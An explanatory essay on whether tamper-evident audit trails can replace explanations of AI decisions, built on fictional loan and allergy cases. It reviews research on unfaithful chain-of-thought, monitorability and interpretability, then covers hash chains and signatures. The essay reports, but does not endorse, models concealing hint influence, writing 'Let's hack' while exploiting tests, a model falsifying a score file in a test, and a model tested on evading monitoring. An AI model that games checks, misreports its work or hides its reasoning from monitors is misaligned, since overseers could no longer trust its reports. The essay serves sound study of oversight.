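# Whether Verifiable Audit Trails Can Replace Explanations of AI Decisions

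## What an audit trail is and what an explanation is

An AI audit trail is a chronological record of what an AI system received and did, together with the configurations and approvals in force at the time. Organisations keep it so that others can later reconstruct what happened. An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why the system produced its output, and it implies what would have changed that output. When a bank, hospital, employer or public office lets an AI system make or shape a decision that harms someone, that person can demand a record, an explanation or both. Some engineers, auditors and software vendors hold that the record should replace the explanation, because explanations of complex models are unreliable and outsiders can check a record. Others hold that the two serve different purposes, and that no audit of records can certify that a system will behave as intended.

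### A refused loan

A fictional case helps to keep the terms apart. A woman applies to a lender for a loan. She earns 42,000 euros a year, her debt payments take 45% of that income (18,900 euros), and she lives in a postcode that the lender flags as risky. The lender's AI system refuses her. Afterwards four parties ask four different things:

- The applicant asks why the system refused her and what she could change.
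- The regulator asks whether the lender followed the rules.
- The court, if she sues, asks who is responsible.
- The engineer who maintains the system asks whether it will happen again.

Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's note, reports the common view that people want to know how a system decided so that they can correct errors, appeal, or improve their next application. An applicant whose income the lender mistyped needs the error corrected, while one whose debts really are at 45% needs to know how far to reduce them. Innovation Toronto, in an item on work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that even an approved applicant may want to know the reasons, because they would help her keep her good credit rating.

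### Audit trail, audit and auditability

Most software keeps a log, but a log is not necessarily an audit trail. NIST's computer security glossary defines an *audit log* as little more than a chronological record of system activities. Its entry for *audit trail* requires a record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" that led to a result. The same entry also lists a looser definition, a record of who used a system and what they did, so usage varies. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a trail that also includes approvals and waivers and is tamper-evident, which means that an outsider can detect later alterations.

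Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for an audit trail with a fictional mortgage assistant. A customer follows its advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was answering customers at the time, which prompt templates and settings were active, who had approved the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to Ojewale and colleagues, these facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads in many organisations, so a bank can have plenty of logs but no audit trail.

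A saved conversation is incomplete in a similar way. ISACA's *The AI Audit Trail*, a newsletter article from an association of IT auditors, describes an assistant that answers a question about executive pay using data the questioner has no right to see. The saved prompt and answer don't show what the assistant retrieved or whether an access check ran.

An audit is work that people do with evidence. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set beforehand. An audit trail may be part of the evidence, but audits also happen without one. Ojewale and colleagues observe that the outside auditors who exposed discriminatory AI systems could typically see little of the internal logs. A trail is also not an audit by itself. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a 2025 survey of AI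 governance, treats the output of automated compliance software as an input to an audit, which still needs a defined scope, authority, independence and a way to correct faults.

A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a defensible verdict. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that act through software tools, lists five questions that the evidence must allow an auditor to answer: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence itself is sound. In the paper, checking a policy against a log yields one of three verdicts: comply, violate, or undecidable. If the check requires a field that none of the relevant recorded steps contains, the verdict is undecidable, however many events the log holds. Suppose the lender's policy requires a loan officer to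 approve every refusal in a flagged postcode, but the log has no field for approvals. An auditor then can't determine from the log whether the lender complied. This result covers only rules that a machine can check, so it does not apply to whether the lender treated the applicant fairly.

Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from explainability, since an auditor can test a system against a standard whether or not anyone can explain its outputs. But they add that explainability contributes to effective auditing, and they count the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing.

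### Explanation, explainability and interpretability

Whether an audit trail can replace an explanation depends on how "explanation" is defined. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a NIST report, uses a deliberately broad definition, the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Under that definition, a good audit trail is already an explanation because it is evidence about a process, so there is no point in asking whether one can replace the other. The dispute requires a narrower definition, an account of why the system produced a particular output that also implies what would have changed that output. A statement of what would have changed the output is a counterfactual explanation, for example "with debt payments at 40% of income, the system would have approved the loan".

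An explanation can be false even when the decision is right, so Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, and plausible if it merely convinces. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials, reports that language models often left out relevant conditions or misrepresented their reasoning even when they judged eligibility correctly.

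*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) adopts a distinction from earlier work between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. For example, a lender can justify refusing a loan to someone who already pays 45% of her income to creditors. If her postcode was the deciding factor in the system's decision, that justification may still hold, but it would be false as an explanation.

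Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain a decision to the people who need an explanation. It depends on the audience as well as the model, because an explanation simple enough for an applicant may omit details that an engineer wants. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, which researchers use to look for some explanations. Other writers use the word differently. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, uses transparency to answer "what happened", explainability to answer "how" and interpretability to answer "why". In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an interpretability approach means replacing an opaque model with one that people can read.

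Alignment is a system's disposition to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in new situations. Compliance is narrower and concerns whether particular acts follow stated rules. The lender's model might have complied with every written rule so far and still go badly wrong on a new kind of applicant. Nian and colleagues point out that even a perfectly aligned model is unauditable if the system around it keeps poor records.

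### Log, audit and explanation of the same refusal

In the loan case, the log entry contains a time, a model version, the income of 42,000 euros, the debt ratio of 45%, the postcode flag and the output "refused". An auditor has to judge that entry against an outside standard. She checks whether the lender had approved this model version and whether its policy allowed the postcode flag as an input. She may also compare applicants with similar finances but different addresses. She then judges whether the lender acted properly.

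Neither the log entry nor a verdict of compliance explains the refusal, because the entry is equally consistent with two explanations. The applicant's debts may have been decisive, in which case the system would have approved her at the same address with debts at 40% of her income (16,800 euros a year), and she can pay some of them off. Or the postcode may have been decisive, in which case the system would have approved her with the same income and debts at an unflagged address. She can then only move, and the regulator may suspect that the flag stands in for something the lender may not lawfully consider. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to use the material in the log to run the recorded model again with one input changed, or examine the model in some other way.

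Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, treats explaining a decision and reproducing it as separate ways to substantiate it, and notes that a bank can do one without the other. It may have a faithful explanation of a mortgage refusal but lack the stored system states needed to rerun the decision. Or it may rerun the handling of a money-laundering alert perfectly without establishing why the system escalated the case. In an experiment on credit data from FICO, a US credit-scoring company, Han also found that a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's threshold. An auditor who has only the updated model can neither reproduce the original refusal nor explain it.

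### When a deployment is high-stakes

A deployment is high-stakes when the harm it can do is serious, hard to reverse, and falls on people who did not choose the system. A poor film recommendation meets none of these conditions, but a loan refusal can meet all three. The applicant may lose a home she had found, a later apology won't restore the sale, and she chose the lender but not its model. Verma and colleagues list areas in which the European Union's AI Act treats systems as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement, healthcare, employment, education and government services. NIST advises developers and deployers to consider increasing transparency and accountability where life or liberty is at stake.

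The same model can be high-stakes in one office and harmless in another, depending on how it is used. Han compares a credit agent that summarises an applicant's file for a human reviewer with the same agent given authority to refuse the loan, and argues that the burden of evidence rises with the authority. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can mislead. Ojewale and colleagues describe a fictional clinical assistant that only drafts visit notes, which doctors remain responsible for checking. In their scenario, the hospital's safety office notices months later a cluster of delayed follow-ups on abnormal test results, many after visits where the doctor had used the assistant. The general reason, according to the trade publication TechTarget, is that the person who makes the final decision may see only what the software selected and summarised.

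### The thesis and the replies to it

The strong form of the thesis is that records make explanations unnecessary. Irons comes close to saying this in *Explainability Theatre*. Irons argues that a language model composes its rationale after the answer and has no access to the computation that produced it, so a sealed record of inputs, model version, policy, output and human review "stands in for the rationale the model could never honestly give". One of the examples is a refused loan. Irons is the founder of Mickai, a company whose product is such a record, so the essay is better evidence that people hold this view than that it is right.

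The essay also makes the more modest claim that an auditor can check any rationale against the record. This works in part for the loan. If the system never received a payment history, an auditor could tell from the record that a rationale citing a missed payment is false, but not whether the debts or the postcode decided the case.

A different claim often accompanies the strong form. Mohamed, the head of the software company Memvid, writes in *When AI Systems Become Auditable by Design* that no explanation can compensate for a system's inability to show its exact state, inputs and actions. If so, an audit requires records, but it does not follow that explanations are unnecessary.

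The weak form of the claim is that records are enough for some purposes. ISACA's article defends a version of it, arguing that to establish how a sensitive answer came about, an organisation has to reconstruct the path of data and controls behind it, which it can do without full interpretability. This is convincing for the question about executive pay, because the fault lay in an access right and a good record shows whether the access check ran. A good record can also answer part of the regulator's question about the loan.

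Scholars also have doubts about explanations, but not all of them propose records instead. Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, dispute the growing consensus that AI must be explainable, arguing that explainability often fails to meet the conditions that would make it a moral or legal requirement. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) cites evidence that marginal changes in an input can alter an explanation without changing the prediction, and argues for "glassbox" AI in place of explanations added afterwards. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an advanced model's reasons, if they exist anywhere, lie in activation patterns that people cannot currently interpret, and that accountability therefore needs a new form of record.

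The usual reply to the strong form is that audit trails and explanations serve different purposes. Brandes quotes the scholar Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A lender that hands over a flawless record has met only part of that obligation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes explanation a condition of procedural justice and requires it to support objections. The applicant could spot a mistyped income in a list of her own inputs, but she could not learn from the list what to change.

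Another reply, most relevant to the engineer's question, is that auditing cannot certify alignment. An audit trail covers only decisions the system has already made, while alignment also includes what it would do in new situations. Even a complete and honest trail of past loan decisions therefore cannot fully answer the engineer's question. An explanation of one refusal cannot either, so this limit of records is no reason to prefer explanations.

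## What can be recorded of what a system knew

When an AI decision harms someone, the dispute is often about what the system knew at the time. A refused loan applicant may suspect that the lender's system knew her postcode, and a hospital may deny that its system knew about a patient's allergy. "Knew" can mean at least five things here, and a log alone can establish only three of them.

### Five senses of "knew"

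Let X be a piece of information and t the moment of the decision. The claim that the system knew X at time t can mean any of these:

- Supplied: the input that the model received contained X.
- Retrieved: the system searched a larger collection, such as a database or a patient's file, and selected X.
- Represented: the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing the input, carried X in some form.
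- Influential: without X, the output would have been different, or at least more or less likely.
- Stated: the model wrote X in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before its answer or action.

A system can know something in one sense but not in another. A program may retrieve a passage but leave it out of the model's input because the input is full. The model may represent a fact, or mention it in its reasoning text, without the fact affecting its answer. Information can also change the answer without appearing in the reasoning text. Some knowledge comes from training rather than from any input, and although a log can identify the model version, it doesn't list what that version learned.

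A log alone can establish that X was supplied, retrieved or stated, because in each case text passes from one component to another and software can copy it on the way. But the log can be wrong about what the model received if the text is copied too early. If a hospital logs 60 pages as they leave its system, and a later component drops 25 of them to fit the model's input limit, the log correctly records what the hospital sent but includes 25 pages the model never received. A log of the model's statements can show that it wrote X, but not that X is true or that it mattered.

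The influence of a piece of information X is the difference between what the system did and what it would have done without X. An audit trail cannot record this difference as the system runs, because the system never ran without X. Someone has to run the model again without X to measure it.

Software can store a language model's internal states as they occur, but only as a long list of unlabelled numbers. The model has no variable named "allergy" that a log could copy. Some other AI systems have labels that engineers defined in advance. For example, the self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 logged the kinds of object it had classified her as.

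### An allergy note on page 40

In a fictional case, a doctor gives a patient's 60-page record to a hospital's clinical assistant, which runs on a language model, and asks which antibiotic to prescribe for a chest infection. A note on page 40 describes a severe allergic reaction to penicillin in 2019. The assistant recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient needs intensive care.

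The hospital's log holds the time, the model version, the 60 pages exactly as the model received them, and the recommendation. An auditor can establish from it that the model had the note, and that settles some questions. The company that built the assistant can't blame the hospital for leaving the note out, and the hospital can't claim that the allergy was missing from its files. But the log does not show whether the model used the note, and at least three accounts fit every line of it:

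- The model did not pick up the note among 60 pages. The hospital should then put allergies at the top of the input.
- The model picked up the note but did not connect penicillin with amoxicillin when it chose the drug. The hospital should then have conventional software check each recommendation against the patient's allergies.
- The model made the connection but discounted the allergy, because page 52 reports a negative allergy test that a clerk had filed in the wrong patient's record. The fault then lies in the filing.

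A good log is more informative in a variant of the case. Many assistants search a long record and pass only a few passages to the model. Suppose the search selected eight passages but not page 40, because the note there used the word "anaphylaxis" and the search looked for "antibiotic" and "chest infection". A log of the search results would show that the model never received the note. Investigators could then concentrate on the search component, without needing to ask how the model reasons about allergies.

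If the model had the note, an auditor can test the note's influence by running the recorded model again on altered inputs, as in the loan case. She needs many runs because language models can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the assistant recommends amoxicillin in 96 of 100 runs with the note and in 97 of 100 without it. The note then had no measurable effect. If the figures were 30 and 97, the note would usually prevent the recommendation, and this patient's case would be an exception. She can also change the note to read "allergic to amoxicillin". If the recommendation then disappears, the model probably uses the note but fails to connect the drug named in the original note with amoxicillin. Other software estimates, without reruns, how much each part of an input contributed to an output, but those methods can also fail.

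| Sense of "knew" | Question about the allergy note | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Did the model's input contain page 40? | A log of the exact input |
| Retrieved | Did the search select page 40? | A log of the search and its results |
| Represented | Did the model's internal states carry the allergy? | The internal states and a method for reading them |
| Influential | Would the recommendation have changed without the note? | Repeated runs with and without the note |
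| Stated | Did the reasoning text mention the allergy? | A log of the full reasoning text |

### The chain of thought as a record of reasoning

Reruns are slow and require access to the same model. A chain of thought can be read without a rerun, but it may not be an accurate account of how the model used its information. International guidance on AI agents from July 2026 includes a principle of auditability, under which authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. It asks developers to log reasoning traces along with inputs, tool calls and outputs. The traces should cover how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. A trace can include a statement about that influence, but logging the statement does not show that it is true.

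In *The Reasoning Revolution*, Seifried (2025) argues for such logs from his own experience. Seifried, chief innovation officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, received a message asking why he had created an entry in a project database two months earlier. He could not remember making it. The database's audit log showed that the entry came through an access token he had set up for AI tools. He searched his saved AI conversations and found his original request and the "thinking" text of Claude, Anthropic's model. He had asked for a new project in a database that he named only loosely, and the thinking text showed Claude choosing a different database whose tables "seem more appropriate". Seifried says the reading took 15 minutes, while such reconstructions used to take hours.

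The saved text was clearly useful here. It matched what Claude then did, it gave a sensible reason, and nobody had grounds to suspect a hidden one. But Seifried writes that the thinking logs held the complete decision chain, and he did not test that. He would have had to repeat the request with, for example, the databases listed in another order, to see whether something the text doesn't mention had affected the choice. Part of the benefit also came from his own saved request, which records the input rather than the model's reasoning.

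In the allergy case, if the reasoning text included the words "no known allergies", the auditor could use page 40 to show that the statement was false. If the text mentioned the penicillin allergy and then recommended amoxicillin, she would have good evidence that the model had picked up the note. If it did not mention allergies at all, she would not know whether the model had missed the note or had taken it into account without mentioning it. How much she could infer from the omission would depend on how often models leave out things that influenced them.

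### How researchers measure faithfulness

Researchers can't directly observe whether a chain of thought accurately reflects what produced the output, so they introduce an influence themselves and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they put biasing features into prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers to the sample questions, or an answer attributed to an authority. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, these features shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning text never mentioned them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the result as rationalisation, in which the models derived answers from superficial cues and then produced reasoning that supported them.

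Later studies turned this into a standard test with four steps:

1. The researchers put a multiple-choice question to the model and note its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. They count the hint as influential only if the model's answer changes, and changes to C.
4. For those cases only, they check whether the reasoning text acknowledges the hint.

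The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the text acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the text acknowledges it in 12 of those 30, the rate is 40%.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this test in 2025 to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They used six kinds of hint on questions from two benchmarks, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful texts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so length and detail were not signs of honesty. Further training that rewarded correct final answers improved the rates modestly before the gains levelled off. In settings where training had taught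 models to exploit a hint for reward, their text mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

Both models date from early 2025, and newer results vary widely. Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, hints changed the model's answer to the hinted one 10,276 times. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict the rate well.

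These percentages depend heavily on who judges the text. Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The second method first searched the text for telltale phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. Both methods judged the same cases:

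| Kind of hint | Acknowledged, Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because the two methods measure different things. A text that mentions the professor and then argues independently for the same answer passes the phrase search, but may fail with a judge that checks for reliance on the hint. The choice of method also changes the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh with the Sonnet judge, at 68.3%, and first with the other method, at 98.9%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% in the Anthropic study. Young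 attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

An auditor therefore cannot rely on any single rate from this literature to decide how far to trust a given text. The kind of influence matters at least as much as the model. In Young's results, acknowledgment rates were higher for hints about rule-breaking than for hints that exert social pressure. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An allergy note differs from both a planted hint and a multiple-choice cue, so these figures do not show how often a clinical assistant would mention one.

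Researchers in these tests also know which influence to look for because they planted it, whereas an auditor investigating an accident usually doesn't. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithfulness without planted hints by checking for inconsistencies in a model's behaviour, such as answering yes to two contradictory questions and giving different reasoning for each. Reasoning models did better than others in that study but were still not entirely faithful.

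A model's chain of thought may name the right considerations even if it played little part in producing the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting the chain of thought short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the text on some tasks, but on others the models reached the same answer regardless. In the latter cases, the text is a poor guide to how the model arrived at its answer, even if everything in it is true.

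### Why an incomplete record can still be useful

Many safety researchers accept these findings and still want to keep chains of thought readable. They care about monitorability, the degree to which a person or an automated monitor can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought. A chain of thought can leave out much of what produced an answer and still reveal a plan to cheat.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by some 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues that a model's written reasoning may be informative. One reason it gives is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. When they exploit flaws in a test or manipulate data, they often write openly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

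The other reason is necessity, which comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A Transformer processes each token, a word or part of a word, through a fixed number of layers. Within that pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To reason further from a late layer's result, the model has to write a token and read it back in at the first layer. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory, and a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through it. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this text by default, because models learn from human language. They do not claim that it contains all the relevant reasoning. A model could write harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating ones internally.

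On this account, a chain of thought is most informative about long, deliberate plans and least informative about quick associations. A model would struggle to carry out a sabotage plan with twenty dependent steps without writing some of them down. The error in the allergy case needs no such plan, because recognising that amoxicillin is a penicillin takes one short step, which a model can make or miss without writing anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts that monitoring will not catch harms that can occur without complex reasoning. An ordinary medical or lending error may well be of that kind.

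*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using a language model to score two aspects of monitorability. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning that leads to the answer. These scores are easy to produce, but they would not help much with page 40. A clear argument from the symptoms to a chest infection, and from the infection to amoxicillin, could score well on both without mentioning allergies.

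Developers could also lose their current ability to monitor a model's reasoning. According to Korbak and colleagues, more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct results, might make the written reasoning drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding reasoning that looks good might make it less honest, and new model designs might move reasoning out of text altogether. There are already signs of decline. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company also reports that Astra is better aligned overall. It concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

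Experts quoted in Fortune (2026) were also concerned about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers. These run information through the same layers several times, allowing more reasoning before the model writes anything. The experts were worried mainly about the precedent. If other companies follow and go further, later models might reason in steps that people cannot read. A record-keeping rule that relies on reasoning text could then remain in force while the text became steadily less informative.

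### Reasoning text that deployers cannot log

A hospital that wants to keep a model's reasoning text often can't get it, because the large providers of closed models (those used over the internet without access to the parameters) do not share the raw chain of thought.

According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking text, while Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's current documentation, *Thinking*, confirms that no setting returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and newer Claude models include it only if the customer requests it. Customers, such as hospitals, also receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they can store but can't read. They send it back so that Claude can continue a conversation.

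OpenAI similarly hides reasoning tokens from customers, and the stored reasoning items remain opaque, according to its developer guide. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that OpenAI exposes the reasoning only in summarised form "for safety". Depending on which version of Claude he used, Seifried may also have read a summary in his logs as a complete decision chain.

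A summary is a weaker record than the original. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an investigator may need a detail that did not seem important at the time. If the full text mentioned the penicillin allergy once in several pages about the infection, the summary might leave it out. The language models that judged faithfulness in Young's study read raw reasoning text, truncated to 4,000 characters, so Young's rates do not apply to summaries.

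Logging the final answer is not a substitute for logging the reasoning text. Young searched both for words that referred to the hints, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. A keyword search can't show that, and a short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out the hint simply because it is short. Either way, a deployer that logs only final answers loses most of these mentions.

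Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold reasoning text from auditors. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend that developers publish internal chains of thought, because publication would put them under pressure to clean up the text. Korbak and colleagues see the same danger and name legal and reputational risk as a likely source of the pressure, but they make no recommendation either way. If courts and regulators treated reasoning text as evidence of what a system knew, developers would have a strong incentive to train models to write text that reads well in court, which would make it less reliable as a record.

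A provider could avoid some of this pressure by keeping the full text confidential and showing it only to an authorised investigator, although the developer would still know that an investigator might read it. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own computers and log everything, including the full text, but that text still has all the limits on faithfulness that Young measured.

### Internal states as records

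If the text is incomplete, an investigator might look at the computation itself. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer for every token it processes. Software can store them, but they take up a lot of space. If the patient's record is 40,000 tokens long and the model has 80 layers that each produce 8,192 numbers per token, one reading of the record produces about 26 billion numbers, or about 52 gigabytes at two bytes per number. An auditor who has the model and the exact input can recompute the activations instead.

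It is harder to find out what the numbers mean. One established tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build a probe for penicillin allergies, they could run the model on thousands of patient records, half of which note the allergy, and train the classifier to predict from the activations alone which records have the note. If the classifier also succeeds on new records, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple program can extract. The model may not use that information, however, so a probe can show that the model represented the allergy even when the allergy had no effect on the recommendation.

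Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words without a separate classifier for each topic. It works in three steps:

1. For a given layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations there would change the activations at the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones.
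2. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 different texts. The result is a matrix J for the layer, which describes the general effect of an activation and leaves out the particulars of any one text.
3. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's own final step, which converts numbers into scores for every token in its vocabulary.

The scores are softmax(W · norm(J · h)), where W is the model's output matrix, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into proportions that sum to one. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. For instance, when Claude read code with a bug that nobody had pointed out, the word "ERROR" appeared in the lens.

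A word in the lens shows at most that the model represented something. To find out whether the model used it, the researchers changed the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a test in which Claude completed a sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that it had used the pattern to reach its answer.

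In another test, the researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. So a model may use a representation in one task and not in another, even when the text is the same. An investigator who finds that the clinical assistant represented the allergy would still need to show that this representation influenced the choice of drug.

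One of Anthropic's examples resembles the allergy case. A user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication and seems unaware of the danger. The words "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the lens while Claude is still reading the message. An auditor of the clinical assistant could look for similar words at page 40 and again where the model chose amoxicillin. If "allergy" appeared only at page 40, she would have some evidence that the model had registered the note and then failed to use it. She could then strengthen the allergy pattern at the second point and see whether the recommendation changed.

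She could conclude little if the word did not appear. The patterns that the lens detects account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and the model handles many tasks without them. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a drug name such as amoxicillin may take several. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens an imperfect tool that captures the model's workings only approximately.

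The words that do appear also need interpretation. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values and "realistic" as it decided on the edit. Anthropic reads "realistic" as a likely sign that the model meant the false data to look plausible. That fits the circumstances, but the word could also appear when a model judges an honest estimate to be realistic. The investigators relied on the file edit, which an ordinary log would contain, to decide which reading made sense.

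This evidence comes mostly from a developer that studied its own models, although Anthropic reports that Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Most deployers could not repeat the work on the systems they use. A hospital that rents a closed model over the internet normally receives only text, so it would depend on the provider to examine the activations. With an open-weight model, the hospital could store the activations itself, and auditors could later check that they match what the model computes from the same input. Even if they match, auditors could disagree about whether they show that the model had registered the allergy.

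## How a record is made verifiable, and what verification proves

An auditor who relies on a log needs assurance that nobody changed it after the event. The organisation that keeps the log is often the one under investigation, so its word is not enough. Cryptographic methods can make changes detectable, and newer ones can prove that a particular model produced a particular output. None of them can prove that a log's contents are true, and most do not protect against events being left out of the log.

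### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common choice for audit trails, produces 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. If a regulator holds the hash of the refused applicant's file, she can hash the file again a year later and compare the two. A match proves that the file has not changed, provided she trusts the function and her copy of the hash.

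A hash chain protects a sequence of entries by including in each entry the hash of the one before. For the loan, a chain might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, application received: income 42,000 euros, debt ratio 45%, postcode flagged | none | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 10:03, model version 7 refuses the loan | 3fa1 | 9c47 |
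| 3 | 10:20, loan officer approves the refusal | 9c47 | b20e |

An auditor checks the chain by recalculating each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. Suppose the lender cleared only version 6 for use, and an employee changes the 7 in entry 2 to a 6. The auditor's calculation now gives e518 for entry 2 instead of the stored 9c47, so the check fails there. If the employee also overwrites the stored hash with e518, entry 2 passes, but the check fails at entry 3, which still lists 9c47 as the previous hash.

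An employee could recalculate entry 3 as well. Its hash would no longer be b20e, but every check within the file would pass. Only someone who had kept the old final hash could detect the change. A chain therefore gives little protection against an insider who can rewrite the whole file, unless someone outside the lender holds a copy of the latest hash.

The chain also doesn't protect against omission. Suppose an employee ran the model at 10:01 without the postcode flag, bypassing the logging software, and the model approved the loan. He then added the flag and ran it again in the normal way. The log would contain the same three entries with the same hashes, and every check would succeed, even though the log lacked the run that would have shown the postcode was decisive. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the software numbers an event only when it logs it.

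In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a logging system for AI agents by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain hash chain revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final event because their design stores each event's hash only in the next event. It revealed none of the ten forks, in which a second recorder produces a different but internally consistent version of the log. The employee who recalculates the whole chain creates such a fork.

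### Signatures and timestamps

A digital signature connects an entry to whoever holds a secret key. The signer's software combines the key with the entry's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature proves that the lender signed exactly this entry, assuming the key belongs to the lender and nobody stole it. The lender then can't plausibly deny signing it. But the lender can sign a false entry or a rewritten chain as easily as a true one. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, calls a signed receipt "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

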